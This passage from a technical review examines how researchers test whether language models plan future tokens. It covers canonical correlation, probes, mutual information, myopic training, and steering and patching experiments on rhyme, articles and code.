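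The hidden state therefore adds no information once the tokens so far are known. A sufficiently flexible regression on the full text up to t would predict the hidden state exactly, leaving no residual to correlate with anything. This would happen whether or not the network plans, so controlling for the full text cannot reveal planning. The argument does not apply directly to the brain recordings, because a listener's brain activity also depends on much besides the story.

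Training can change how easily a linear formula can read information that the tokens already contain. Suppose that two early tokens are each +1 or −1 at random and that a later token is their product. No weighted sum of the two early tokens correlates with the later one. But if the network multiplies them and stores the result, its hidden state will have a canonical correlation of 1 with the later token.

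Comparing the hidden state with a limited baseline, such as static embeddings, can therefore show that the network has computed something. A baseline powerful enough to do the multiplication itself would match the hidden state, so which computations count as new depends on the baseline.

### Choosing what to regress out

Partial CCA removes the influence of chosen control variables before looking for correlated directions. The researcher regresses both the earlier and the later activations on the controls, z, then runs CCA on the two remainders. In the earlier formulas, this means replacing Sxy with

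Sxy − Sxz Szz⁻¹ Szy

and making the equivalent change to Sxx and Syy. As with the canonical directions, the regression coefficients should come from the training documents.

Partial CCA controls for a variable only as well as that variable is measured. Suppose the earlier and later states each correlate 0.7 with the topic and are otherwise unrelated, so their correlation with each other is 0.49. Regressing out the topic itself reduces this to 0. But if the available measure of the topic correlates only 0.7 with the real topic, the partial correlation is still 0.33, which a reader could mistake for evidence of planning.

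The controls also have to fit the claim. To show that a state contains more than the current word, the researcher should control for the token's identity and position. Regressing on the token's embedding is not enough, as the loudness example shows. Subtracting the average hidden state for each token in the vocabulary removes every effect of its identity, but leaves zero for any token that occurs only once.

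To show that a state contains more than the topic, a researcher can subtract the mean of the preceding states or regress out averaged static embeddings. Both controls would be wrong for testing a claim that the network plans the subject of a whole passage, because they could remove the plan.

To show that a model prepares for later tokens, a researcher has to rule out computation that serves the next token. The natural control is to regress out the network's prediction for that token, because this also removes many of the features that Wu and colleagues call breadcrumbs. At the last layer, however, the scores for all possible next tokens are a linear function of the hidden state, apart from a rescaling. There are usually far more scores than activations, so regressing out every score removes the state completely. The researcher can instead regress out a short summary of the prediction, such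 as its leading principal components, or take the earlier state from a middle layer.

Controlling for the next-token prediction can remove evidence of planning. A plan to reach a rhyme may already affect the next word, and the regression would remove that effect. Regressing out all the tokens between t and t+k is worse, because those are the tokens a plan should affect.

Controlling for the identities of all earlier tokens is rarely practical. With 100 earlier tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, it would require five million indicator variables. A linear regression on those variables would still not remove effects that depend on combinations of tokens. An untrained network's activations also depend on such combinations, so any remaining correlation should be compared with the same calculation on a network with random weights.

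### Confounds, symptoms and controls

| Confound | Symptom | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Content shared by a whole passage, such as its topic | A flat tail that remains after shuffling positions within each text | Subtract the mean of the preceding states, or compare with averaged static embeddings |
| Features that stay active over a phrase | Slow decay, with drops at phrase boundaries in anchored curves | Anchor at boundaries and compare the state with earlier and later inputs |
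| Averaging by attention | A flat or slowly falling curve in a network with random weights | Subject an untrained network of the same design to the same analysis |
| Position in the document or line | Correlation near 1 at every offset, or a curve that rises and falls regularly | Subtract a mean for each position and compare matching positions |
| Extreme activations | A few tokens determine the first canonical direction | Exclude those tokens from both sides |
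| Predictable text | Static embeddings give a similar curve | Report how far the hidden state exceeds the static-embedding baseline |
| Identity of the current token | Correlation disappears after subtracting the average state for each token | Keep that subtraction in the main analysis |
| Prediction of the next token | Correlation falls sharply after regressing out a summary of the prediction | Start at t+2 and report results with and without the regression |

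## Regression, probes and mutual information as cross-checks

A high canonical correlation doesn't show what the two states share, because CCA finds whichever linear combinations of them correlate most. If a claim is about something specific, such as a rhyme word or the length of an answer, predicting that directly is better. CCA also misses non-linear codes, such as the plan in the earlier example, which appeared in the later state only after being multiplied by another feature.

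### Regression on a named target

Linear regression fits weights for the earlier activations only, to predict a target the researcher has fixed. Its score, R², is the share of the target's variance that the prediction accounts for. If the target is a single number, CCA has no combination of later activations to fit, so the squared canonical correlation equals R².

Regression has a lower noise floor than CCA because its target is fixed. With 100 components and 1,000 independent samples, a regression predicting an unrelated target gives an average R² of about 0.1 on the data used for fitting. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.32, about half the top correlation of 0.6 from CCA.

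The two methods differ more when the target is the whole later state, because regression is then scored on all the later activity instead of only the best-matched part. In the two-unit example, when f has variance 9, the earlier state explains 64% of the variance of s, so the canonical correlation is 0.8. But s makes up only a tenth of each later unit's variance, so R² is 0.064.

Regression can also give different results in the two directions, which CCA cannot, but the difference does not show which state influences the other. Suppose the earlier state contains only a variable s with variance 1, and the later state contains s and an unrelated variable g with variance 9. Predicting the later state from the earlier one gives an R² of 0.1, and the reverse gives 1, because the later state contains everything in the earlier one plus g.

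Text that the model goes on to write is a more useful target than its later activations, because it rules out the possibility that a later state merely retains old information. The hidden state may still predict this text only because the text is easy to predict from what came before.

### Non-linear measures and their costs

A non-linear probe can find information that linear regression misses, but it may do the computation itself. In the earlier example of a token that is the product of two others, a probe with its own hidden layer can do the multiplication, so it will succeed even if the network only stored the two tokens separately.

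Mutual information does not require a trained predictor. For two discrete variables A and B it is

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

and it is zero only if they are independent. In the example where the plan appears only in a product, it is one bit.

Mutual information is hard to estimate for vectors of thousands of numbers. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues train an autoencoder that replaces each set of hidden states with one entry from a fixed codebook, then count how often pairs of entries occur together. Their codebooks have 256 entries for the hidden states of the whole prompt and 64 for each later state, so there are 16,384 possible pairs. With N independent samples, counting overestimates the mutual information by roughly (255 × 63)/(2N ln 2) bits, which is 0.12 bits for 100,000 samples and 0.012 bits for a million.

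The paper gives this error the opposite sign and corrects for it by adding the term. That must be wrong for unrelated codes, because their true mutual information is zero and the estimate cannot be negative, so any error makes the estimate too high. The wrong sign probably matters little here, since the paper reports large samples and almost identical values from different estimators.

The compression could be a bigger problem, because it could discard a plan that occupies a small part of the hidden state. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct the activations, so it mostly preserves whatever accounts for most of their size, as a PCA cut-off does. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial pairs with known mutual information, and the estimates were in the right order. But the shared variable in those tests determined which hidden states appeared, so it was much easier to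 preserve than one small component would be.

| Measure | Direction | Non-linear dependence | Risk that the added model does the predicting | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | Same result both ways | Missed | Low, but it chooses its own target | About 50 independent samples per feature for a correlation of 0.3 |
| Linear regression | Can differ by direction | Missed | Low | Less than CCA for a single target |
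| Non-linear probe | Can differ by direction | Found if the probe can learn it | High | Grows with the size of the probe |
| Mutual information between codes | Same result both ways | Found if the codes preserve it | Low, if each code is fitted separately | Enough to count all pairs of codes |

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues object that a probe's error depends on how variable its target is. In a simplified version of their example, X is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10. One target is always 0, and the other equals X half the time and 0 otherwise. A probe given X predicts the first target perfectly, although that target shares no information with X. It often fails on the second, which shares 1.66 bits with X. This is a good reason not to compare raw errors across offsets, but a weaker argument against R², which measures the improvement over guessing the average.

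### Four tokens from one hidden state

In *Future Lens*, Pal and colleagues tried to predict GPT-J-6B's next four tokens from a single hidden state, using passages from The Pile. They trained linear probes on 100,000 tokens and tested them on 1,000. They kept only positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text.

A baseline model using word-pair frequencies from 900,000 documents predicted the second token ahead correctly 20.1% of the time. Linear probes at layer 14 were right about 24% of the time when the last token of the context had at least four characters, and 25–27% when it was shorter. Simple word statistics can therefore achieve most of the probes' accuracy.

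Their best method was right 52% and 47% of the time in the same two cases. It inserted the hidden state into another run of GPT-J, after a trained prompt of ten vectors, and recorded what the model predicted next. But the added model here is GPT-J itself, with 14 layers still to run, and it also received the tokens in between, so it could read "New" when predicting "York" two tokens ahead. The result shows that the hidden state supplies useful context for completing a phrase, but not that the state already contains "York".

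Accuracy fell slowly over this short range. For names that span several tokens, it was 44% at the second token, 42% at the third and 37% at the fourth. Accuracy depended much more on how predictable the text was. At the second token, it rose from 26% where GPT-J's confidence in its next token was below 30% to 95% where that confidence was above 90%. Four tokens are too few to tell whether the model is planning ahead or completing a familiar phrase.

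### Numbers up to 172 tokens ahead

*Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* covers a much longer range. It prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to guess the heights of random British adults, 60 numbers in a row. Each model produced 69 sequences with different starting numbers. The researchers fitted a separate linear regression at each offset from 0 to 172 tokens to predict later numbers from the hidden state. They used LASSO, which penalizes large weights and sets many of them to zero.

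R² fell steeply as the offset increased in both models. At a fixed offset of eight tokens, which reaches the third number after a comma, R² rose as the sequence went on, to nearly 0.8 for Llama and almost 1 for Qwen. The researchers conclude that a model revises its plan early in a response and commits to it as it writes more.

A simpler explanation is possible because the models always chose the most probable token, so the starting number determined the entire sequence. A hidden state that only identified its sequence would contain enough information to recover every later number, although a linear formula might not be able to extract it. Greedy generation also often makes language models repeat themselves. If the sequences settled into repeating patterns, the last few numbers would predict the next ones almost perfectly, which would make R² rise over the course of the output.

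A regression at one position also has only 69 cases for 4,096 activations, so without a penalty it could fit any set of later numbers perfectly. LASSO reduces this freedom but doesn't remove it, so R² needs to be measured on starting numbers that were not used to fit the regression. Regressing each number on the previous few numbers in the text would give a baseline for repetition. Only a higher R² than this baseline's would suggest that the hidden state contains more than the recent output makes obvious.

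### Foresight during written reasoning

Many current models write out intermediate steps before answering, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* probed hidden states during this reasoning on 12 tasks, with up to 4,000 training problems and 500 test problems per task. It used Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that the researchers had trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning. The probe passed each hidden state through a small non-linear network and then the model's own output layer.

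The probes predicted tokens one to eight positions ahead, and a prediction counted as correct if the actual token was among the probe's top five. For the specially trained model, accuracy was above 50% for the next two tokens and then generally declined, especially on tasks that depend on general knowledge. It stayed higher for longer on structured tasks such as Parity, where the model must determine whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times. But the model's reasoning on these tasks follows a regular pattern, which makes later tokens easier to predict from the text alone. A baseline that sees only the last few tokens would show how much of the accuracy at larger offsets comes from this pattern.

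Parity is more informative when the target is the final answer. If each digit is equally likely to match or not, the count so far doesn't help predict the answer until the last digit, so persistent information about the count can't help the probe. The network could still work ahead in principle, because the remaining digits are in the prompt.

The probes found no sign that the model encoded the answer before it counted the last digit. In the specially trained model, they gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 after the fourth-last, third-last and second-last digits were counted, then 0.97 after the last. In Qwen3-32B, the probability rose from 0.51 to 0.94 at the same point. A different probe might find an answer encoded earlier in another form, but these results are good evidence that the answer was not readily available before the last digit.

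On multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, the probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the reasoning. But on almost all tasks, these early predictions were right less often than the same model's answers without written reasoning, so they probably reflect an initial guess more than a completed chain of reasoning.

The probes were also used to predict the total length of the reasoning from its first tokens. This mostly failed, but worked well on Parity and Subsum (finding the largest sum of any subsequence in a list of numbers). On both tasks the model works through the input item by item, so a longer input leads to longer reasoning. A probe can therefore predict the length of the reasoning from a hidden state that records only the length of the input and nothing about the steps to come.

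A third task, Cycle, supports this explanation. The model has to decide whether two points in a network are connected, and the length of its reasoning depends on the path between them rather than the size of the input. The probes could not predict this length reliably. Comparing problems with inputs of equal length would be a useful control. It would also be worth applying to the earlier work by Dong and colleagues, which predicted the length of a whole response from its prompt.

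### Two tasks with opposite curves

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured mutual information between the hidden states of a whole prompt, in every layer except the last, and the last-layer state at each later step. They trained transformers with the architecture of GPT-3 Small on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model continued sentences from a context-free grammar, using four million sentences of 16 to 67 tokens. In the second, it found a path through a network of numbered points, using 16 million examples for each of two path lengths. The prompt listed the connections in random order, and the model wrote a path from point 1 to point 2 that passed through two other points in the short version and four in the long one.

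On the grammar, mutual information was highest at offset 0 and fell to about a fifth of that by offset 10. A larger model, with 0.3 billion parameters, showed the same rapid decay. On path-finding, mutual information did not decay steadily. In the short version, the prompt's hidden states shared more information with the step that chose the second intermediate point than with the step that chose the first. In the long version, mutual information stayed comparatively high across all four choices.

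The contrast between the two curves is good evidence that the measurement responds to the task. Alone, the fall on the grammar could come from codes that preserve too little about later steps, and the flat curve on path-finding could come from something that inflates every estimate equally. But the same architecture and type of measurement gave different shapes on the two tasks, and neither explanation can easily account for both. Each curve is scaled to its own maximum, however, so we can't tell from them which task produces more shared information overall.

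The most important remaining confound is how much each prompt determines what follows. Each path-finding prompt has two correct paths, so if the model answers correctly, at most one bit of uncertainty remains. In the grammar, each symbol expands at random in one of three to five ways, and every new expansion adds uncertainty that the prompt cannot resolve. Mutual information with the prompt would therefore fall faster on the grammar even if both networks used all the information in the prompt.

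The structure of the path-finding prompts could also explain the rise. The goal is connected to only two points, each the last intermediate point on a correct path, so the model can find both just by looking up the goal's connections. This lookup would be the first step if the model works backwards from the goal, as Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest. But the prompt's hidden states might also record these connections without the model using them to choose a path.

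The tasks also differed in training, because the network had to predict every token on the grammar, so each hidden state was also used for the next prediction, while on path-finding only errors in the answer counted. Training could therefore shape how the network processed the connections only by improving its answer. This makes preparation more likely on path-finding, but it also makes the task a poor guide to models trained on ordinary text.

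Mutual information can also increase just because the later states are more varied. Suppose one later code has two equally likely values and the prompt determines it completely, so the mutual information is one bit. If the next code has 16 equally likely values and the prompt narrows them to four, the mutual information rises to two bits, even though the prompt no longer determines the code. Dividing each mutual information by the entropy of its code would help, since the result falls from 1 to 0.5.

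Comparing paths within each path-finding prompt avoids several of these problems. Besides the two correct paths, the prompt contains decoy paths that start at point 1 but never reach the goal. In the short version, the prompt's hidden states shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with a decoy. In the long version, they shared 1.45 times as much. Both figures are for problems that the model solved, and for models trained only to predict the next token. A network that only recorded which points appeared in the prompt should give a ratio of about 1. The two connections to the goal could still raise the ratio, so a better decoy would have an equally conspicuous end point.

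A useful baseline for both tasks would be to train the same kind of autoencoder on the prompt's static embeddings, in their original order, and recompute the mutual information. If the curve for path-finding stayed equally high, it would reflect information that was already easy to extract from the prompt. A much lower curve would suggest that the network had done some of the path-finding.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also tried non-linear probes on the grammar with the larger model. The probes predicted tokens clearly better than chance only at offset 0, and their errors in predicting later hidden states hardly changed with offset. The researchers say these results set an upper limit on what linear probes could extract. That holds only if training finds the best non-linear probe, which is doubtful with inputs of several hundred thousand numbers. A linear regression on a few components might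 do better.

Their results for ordinary web text cover a longer range, but only of earlier tokens. In an eight-layer model, they measured the mutual information between the last-layer state that determines the next token and each 16-token block in the preceding 192 tokens. It was highest for the most recent block and fell with distance.

Their formula does not support their further conclusion that most of the information in the last block comes from its final token. They subtract the information in the first 15 tokens from the information in all 16, which gives what the final token adds to the other 15 rather than what those 15 add to it. The difference was about 0.3, on a scale where the largest mutual information is 1, so the first 15 tokens may already carry much of the information.

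### A network trained to have predictive states

A positive control is a case where the effect is known to be present, so a good measure should detect it. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) describe a training method that could provide one. The transformer learns to predict the next token and also learns hidden states from which a small added network can predict the next hidden state, given the next token. Teoh and colleagues prove that if both predictions are perfect, each hidden state contains everything in the preceding text that is relevant to predicting the rest.

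One study trained eight-layer transformers on TinyStories, a collection of 2.7 million short synthetic stories, then froze the networks and fitted 20 linear probes to each, one for every offset from 1 to 20 tokens. It reports results as differences in probe error from a standard transformer, so they do not show how fast accuracy decays with offset. Networks trained to predict the next hidden state matched the standard transformer at offset 1 and gave the best predictions at long range, whether they were trained to predict one step ahead or eight.

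Training a network to predict several tokens at once worked less well. In the same comparison, probe performance on those networks declined sharply with offset, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found that multi-token training only slightly slowed the decay on their grammar. Training a network to predict the next hidden state therefore seems the better choice for a positive control.

A researcher could compute offset curves for this network and a standard one, using the same stories and the same number of components. The number must match because the training also makes hidden states more compact. On a dataset of taxi routes, Teoh and colleagues measured an effective dimension of 53 with this training and 160 for the standard transformer. If a researcher kept 53 components from one network and 160 from the other, with 1,000 independent samples, noise alone would give top correlations of 0.45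 and 0.73, and the standard network would look more predictive.

The control is limited because the added network receives the actual next token. Suppose every token is random and each hidden state stores only the current one. The added network can then predict the next state perfectly by copying the next token, even though the canonical correlation between any two states is zero. Good performance on the training objective therefore doesn't guarantee a high offset curve. The linear probes receive no later tokens, so they are better evidence that this network's states predict later text.

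The opposite error is also possible. The added network takes the current hidden state and predicts a change to it, so training may reduce the prediction error by making neighbouring states more alike. This persistence would raise the offset curve even at offsets where the states contain no extra information about later text, so the comparison needs the same controls for persistence as any other offset curve. If CCA still separated the two networks at the offsets where the probes do, this would show that CCA can detect predictive information in hidden states. It would not show that either network plans, because a state can summarize everything relevant to the rest of a story without the network having chosen how the story ends.

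## Testing whether later steps depend on the correlated state

Canonical correlations, probes and mutual information describe what a hidden state contains. Researchers can find out why the information is there only by changing how the network learns, and whether later steps depend on it only by changing the hidden state and observing those steps.

### Cutting the training signal from later tokens

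Pre-caching, or computation that helps only later predictions, can arise because errors at late positions also correct the computation at earlier ones. Write θᵢ for the weights as used at position i, and ℓⱼ for the prediction error at position j. The network uses the same weights everywhere, so the gradients (the corrections from each error) add up:

total gradient = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∇θᵢ ℓⱼ

Wu and colleagues point out that the terms with j greater than i are the ones that encourage pre-caching.

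In myopic training, a position that attends to an earlier one reads a copy of the earlier hidden state that passes no gradient back. Later positions can still use the features in that state, but training no longer rewards the network for computing features there to help them, which is called pre-caching. The features they use are breadcrumbs, which the network computed for the earlier position's own prediction. The difference in loss between the myopic and normal networks, called the myopia gap, therefore estimates how much pre-caching reduces the loss.

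### A task that requires preparation

Wu and colleagues first tried this on an artificial task. At each position n, the network receives a random number xₙ and a switch that is on with probability p. The network has to output xₙ if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten inputs if it is on. Computing sin(10xₙ) doesn't help with the output at position n, because the sum covers only earlier inputs.

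A two-layer transformer can solve this by computing each sine at its own position in the first layer and adding ten of them in the second. If it doesn't compute the sines in advance, it has to compute ten of them from the raw inputs in a single layer. The table gives the loss divided by p, which would be 1.26 for a network that always outputs zero.

| Probability that the switch is on | Myopic training | Normal training |
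|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.26 | 0.0074 |
| 30% | 1.03 | 0.0030 |
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.016 |
| 1% | 1.10 | 0.096 |

At p = 0.01, each sine has a 90% chance of never being needed (0.99¹⁰), but the normally trained network learned to compute it in advance. Linear probes recovered sin(10xₙ) from the first-layer state at position n. The probes could not have computed the sine from xₙ, because the two have almost no correlation.

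An offset curve for this network would be hard to interpret. Suppose the first-layer state holds sin(10xₙ) and the second-layer state holds only the sum. Each sine is one of ten independent terms, so the canonical correlation between the first-layer state at n and the second-layer state at n+k is 1/√10, or 0.32, for offsets of 1 to 10 and zero after that. A network that copied the raw inputs forward could have a correlation near 1 without preparing anything. The second-layer states that Wu and colleagues examined contained many leftover inputs from earlier positions, so the curve could be high because of those inputs, even though the network does prepare.

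### Ordinary text and larger models

On ordinary text, preparation seems to matter much less. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture on 4.6 million passages of web text, each cut to 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with normal training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a network that could not read earlier positions. Context therefore reduced the loss by 2.05 in the normal network and 1.93 in the myopic one, so about 94% of the benefit of context remained without pre-caching.

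The myopic network was better at the start of a text and fell behind as the context grew, as we would expect if the normal network gives up a little accuracy now for accuracy later. The overall gap could be small even if the normal network prepares a lot, provided that preparation hurts current predictions almost as much as it helps later ones. To check, Wu and colleagues trained another network that read its past states from the finished normal network and had only the present prediction to improve. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the normal network's, so the normal network was sacrificing very little. However, the passages were 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for long-range preparation to help.

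They also compared normal and myopic training in Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap grew with model size. The models started from normally trained checkpoints, so the gap may partly reflect how well each size adapts to the new training rule. The trend is suggestive, but training models myopically from the beginning would give better evidence.

The same comparison could help interpret an offset curve. If a normal and a myopic network trained on the same text had the same curve, explaining it would not require preparation. A higher curve for the normal network would suggest that training signals from later positions had raised it, although these signals could also reward the network for keeping a topic easy to read from its hidden state.

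*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) adds a third explanation to pre-caching and breadcrumbs. A network uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that helps at one position can also appear at another where it is useless. For example, a line break might contain rhyme information only because the same weights compute it near the ends of lines, where it helps predict the next word. Myopic training alone doesn't rule this out, so the paper also uses one set of weights up to a chosen position and another set after it. Together, these changes make the first set independent of all later text.

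*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) starts from the same conflict between present and future predictions but changes the architecture. It moves the next-token loss to a separate slot, so that the main stream of hidden states can specialize in information for later positions. The paper reports that the model relies on this stored state when it runs. Such a network could serve as a positive control for preparation, because its training separates next-token prediction from preparation for later positions, while an ordinary hidden state has to support both.

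### Removing canonical directions

Even if training produced a feature for later use, a particular output may not depend on it. A direct test is to remove the correlated directions found by CCA from the earlier state and see whether the later activations change. No published study appears to have done this with canonical directions in a language model, so what follows is a proposal.

1. Fit CCA on training documents, taking the later activations from a higher layer than the earlier ones. Keep the canonical pairs that exceed the noise floor and the static-embedding baseline on test documents.
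2. Remove the chosen directions from the hidden state at step t in the test documents.
3. Run the network on the same tokens as before and record how the activations at t+k change.
4. Remove the directions again, but let the network write its own text from step t+1.
5. Repeat both runs with control directions.

The removal needs care because canonical directions are weights for reading the activations, and subtracting along them can leave much of the variable behind. Suppose two units hold s+g and g, where s and g are independent with variance 1 and only s carries over to later steps. CCA gives the units weights of 1 and −1, since their difference is s. Projecting out that direction leaves s/2 + g in both units, which still has a correlation of 0.45 with s.

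A better edit subtracts from each unit whatever the canonical variable predicts about it. Let r = aᵀ(x − μ) be the canonical variable, scaled to variance 1, where μ is the mean hidden state. The edit is

x → x − r Sxx a

The vector Sxx a contains each unit's covariance with r. In the example, subtracting r along this vector removes s from the first unit and leaves g in both. The subtraction doesn't change the other canonical variables, because they are uncorrelated with r.

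With the tokens fixed, the edit can affect step t+k in a transformer only through attention. The researcher records the change in the later canonical variable and regresses it on r. If a correlation of 0.8 is due entirely to the edited state's effect on the later step, and that effect is linear, the slope will be −0.8. A slope of −0.2 would mean that only a quarter of the correlation is due to that effect. The researcher can also use this run to check whether the edit makes the original tokens between t and t+k less likely.

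When the model regenerates the text after an edit, the edit can also affect later steps through the new words. Step t+k may then fall at a different point in the sentence, so it makes more sense to compare the outputs, or the activations at a matching event such as the rhyme word. Random sampling also changes the text, so the researcher needs unedited samples for comparison. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* made this comparison after changing rhyme features in Qwen3 models. The change altered the second line no more than ordinary sampling did in the two smallest models, but more than sampling did in the 8B and 14B models (8 and 14 billion parameters).

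As a control, the researcher can apply the same edit with random weights in place of a, chosen to remove the same amount of variance from the hidden state. Weights from canonical pairs with correlations near zero, again matched for variance, are a second useful control because they come from the same procedure as a.

| Later activations, tokens fixed | Regenerated text | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
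| Change no more than with controls | Changes no more than with controls | The correlation has another source, such as an earlier word that both positions read, or the network holds a second copy |
| Change no more than with controls | Changes | The state affects the next few tokens, and the rest of the text follows from them |
| Change | The words in between stay the same | Later steps use the information, but it does not shape the path to them |
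| Change | The later output and the words leading to it change | Planning is possible if the removed direction represents that output |

A stored topic could also produce the result in the last row, since removing the fact that a poem is about gardens would change both its words and its ending. To test for a plan, researchers can instead replace r with its value from another text, such as a couplet with a different rhyme, and check whether the network produces that rhyme. This also keeps r within its normal range.

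### How removal can mislead

A null result is weak evidence against dependence because the same information can be in more than one place. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) reports the closest existing experiment, on how a model's answer to one question affects its answer to the next. Removing a single direction at every position in a band of layers left at most 15% of this effect in 19 instruction-tuned models, whereas removing a random direction left 75–106%. Removing the direction only at the answer token and at one layer left 16–88%, because later positions had already received some of the information.

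Later layers can also restore what an edit removes, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) removed a direction linked to a behaviour it calls derailing from all 80 layers of a model. The direction used to test each half of the 100 prompts came from the other half. Removing it reduced derailing from 44 prompts to 14, while removing random directions left it at 42.

An offset analysis can't remove a direction everywhere, as this design does, because that would also edit step t+k, and the activations there would change whether or not they depended on step t. A reasonable compromise is to edit step t at the chosen layer and all higher layers, fitting the directions separately for each layer, and leave later positions unedited. Copies of the removed information at other early tokens would remain.

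A positive result can also be misleading, because directions with equal variance need not be equally important. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), removing eight directions took away at most 1% of the hidden state's length, but it greatly reduced accuracy on subject–verb agreement and had much less effect on a number-comparison task. Removing a canonical direction could therefore reduce accuracy more than removing random ones just because the network uses it for grammar. In a third task, removing the directions lowered the scores of the right and wrong answers almost equally, by 0.44 and 0.45, which looks like a general effect on the output. For a couplet, it would be better to measure the change in the score of "rabbit" relative to a similar word such as "habit".

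*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few dimensions dominate the cosine similarity between hidden states without dominating the model's behavior. Similarly, the top canonical direction might track document position or some other fact that later steps don't use.

Strong edits can also make the output incoherent. When Nainani and colleagues subtracted a feature for an opening bracket while a model was writing code, the model repeated "the" over and over. The feature met their formal criteria for planning, but they excluded such cases because it was unclear whether the edit had removed a plan or disrupted the model.

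### Planning for a word in verse and code

The recent planning studies change features, average directions or whole hidden states instead of canonical directions. Nainani and colleagues looked for features that promote a particular future token and subtracted them. Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers with 16,000 features each, so 100 tokens give about 42 million candidates (the paper's figure of 4.2 million is apparently a mistake). They narrowed these to 20,000–30,000 that together account for at least 60% of the model's prediction of the next token, then tested groups of features that promoted the same future token.

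Given the line about the carrot, the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature passed the planning test. Features for "habit" mattered only at the final word, where they combined with features for the rhyming sound and for compulsion. Lindsey and colleagues had found signs of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku on the same line.

The results were different for code. Among 60 short Python problems that the model could solve, there was clear evidence of planning in 13 and of improvisation in 11. In one problem, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. A feature for "1" was already active at the word "sorted", 11 tokens before the model wrote the number. Subtracting this feature made the model close the bracket early and leave out the instruction to use the second element.

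The base model, without instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 24 problems, the chance of all six being planning problems would be about 1 in 80. However, the planning problems may have been harder. An intervention that corrected an error gives stronger evidence. On one problem, the base model had features for the "2" in the correct formula and for a minus sign in a wrong one. Subtracting the minus-sign features led it to write the correct formula, which general damage would be unlikely to do.

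### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

Steering means adding a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs. Maar and colleagues used it on 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each of ten rhyme families, such as "-ight" and "-ain", they averaged the activations at the end of 85 opening lines. They multiplied the difference between two rhyme families' averages by 1.5 to get a steering vector. They added this vector at one token and one layer, then sampled a second line 50 times for each of 20 new opening lines.

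Steering at the last word of the first line produced the target rhyme almost as often as the models rhymed without steering, except in a few models that rhymed poorly anyway. For example, Gemma-2-9B originally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards "-ight" it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test whether the words before the rhyme had also changed to fit it, the researchers deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the final word without steering, using only the remaining words. Every model produced a word with the deleted rhyme more often than chance, and did so about as often for steered lines as for unsteered ones.

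This is good evidence that the intervention changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme word itself. But the steering vector may also encode a theme, since words ending in "-ight" include "night", "light" and "bright", which are related in meaning. A line about stars would tend to end in "night" even if the model had planned nothing. Rhyme families whose words have little meaning in common would make a better test.

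Maar and colleagues also traced the effect in Gemma-2-9B to two attention heads, which carry information between positions. In four couplets, copying these heads' output from a steered run into an unsteered one reproduced 59–93% of the effect on the choice between the original and steered continuations. The heads attended to the last word and line break of the first line throughout the second line, but they affected the output only at certain positions, usually near the end.

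A separate experiment steered models towards different answers to questions. In all 23 models, steering from a noun that takes "an" towards one that takes "a" also changed the article. The article usually comes one word before the noun, so this involves planning over a much shorter distance than rhyming does.

### Planning in five sizes of Qwen3

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* tested this kind of short plan in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an". The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the 14B model reliably chose "an" when it was correct. In a similar task, small models wrote "there are 1 dog", so they could work out the number but did not use it to choose the verb.

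Setting the features for the coming noun to zero made "an" less likely in cases where it was the correct article, and multiplying them by five made it more likely. Changing random features had little effect. Changing the noun features had much less effect when the researchers prevented them from influencing other features. This suggests that the noun features work partly through separate features for the article, and do not just happen to push the output towards "an".

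Rhyming was harder. The researchers reduced the rhyme features at the end of the first line and increased those for a different rhyme. The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without steering, the 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. Steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, but these changes did not make the new rhyme more likely, since the models produced it just as often after their original words while steering continued.

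The same paper re-examined the finding by Dong and colleagues that a probe can predict which animal a model will introduce into a story. The probe worked well in Llama-3-8B, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.6–0.7 at almost every layer. The researchers then used activation patching, replacing all the activations at the last token of the prompt with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model tested, the new animal appeared less than 10% of the time, so the choice of animal mostly did not depend on the information that could be read at that token.

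### Swapping the hidden state at the line break

Ma and Rui compared probes and patching on couplets in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They trained the probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break predicted the upcoming rhyme word much better than probes one token later, although the rhyme was about eight tokens away. On general text, probes eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

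The researchers tested patching on pairs of opening lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They replaced the state at the line break in one line with the state from the other and counted how often the model produced the other line's rhyme. Each rate comes from five pairs, with 20 samples per pair.

| Largest model in each family | Other rhyme after patching the last word | Other rhyme after patching the line break |
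|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
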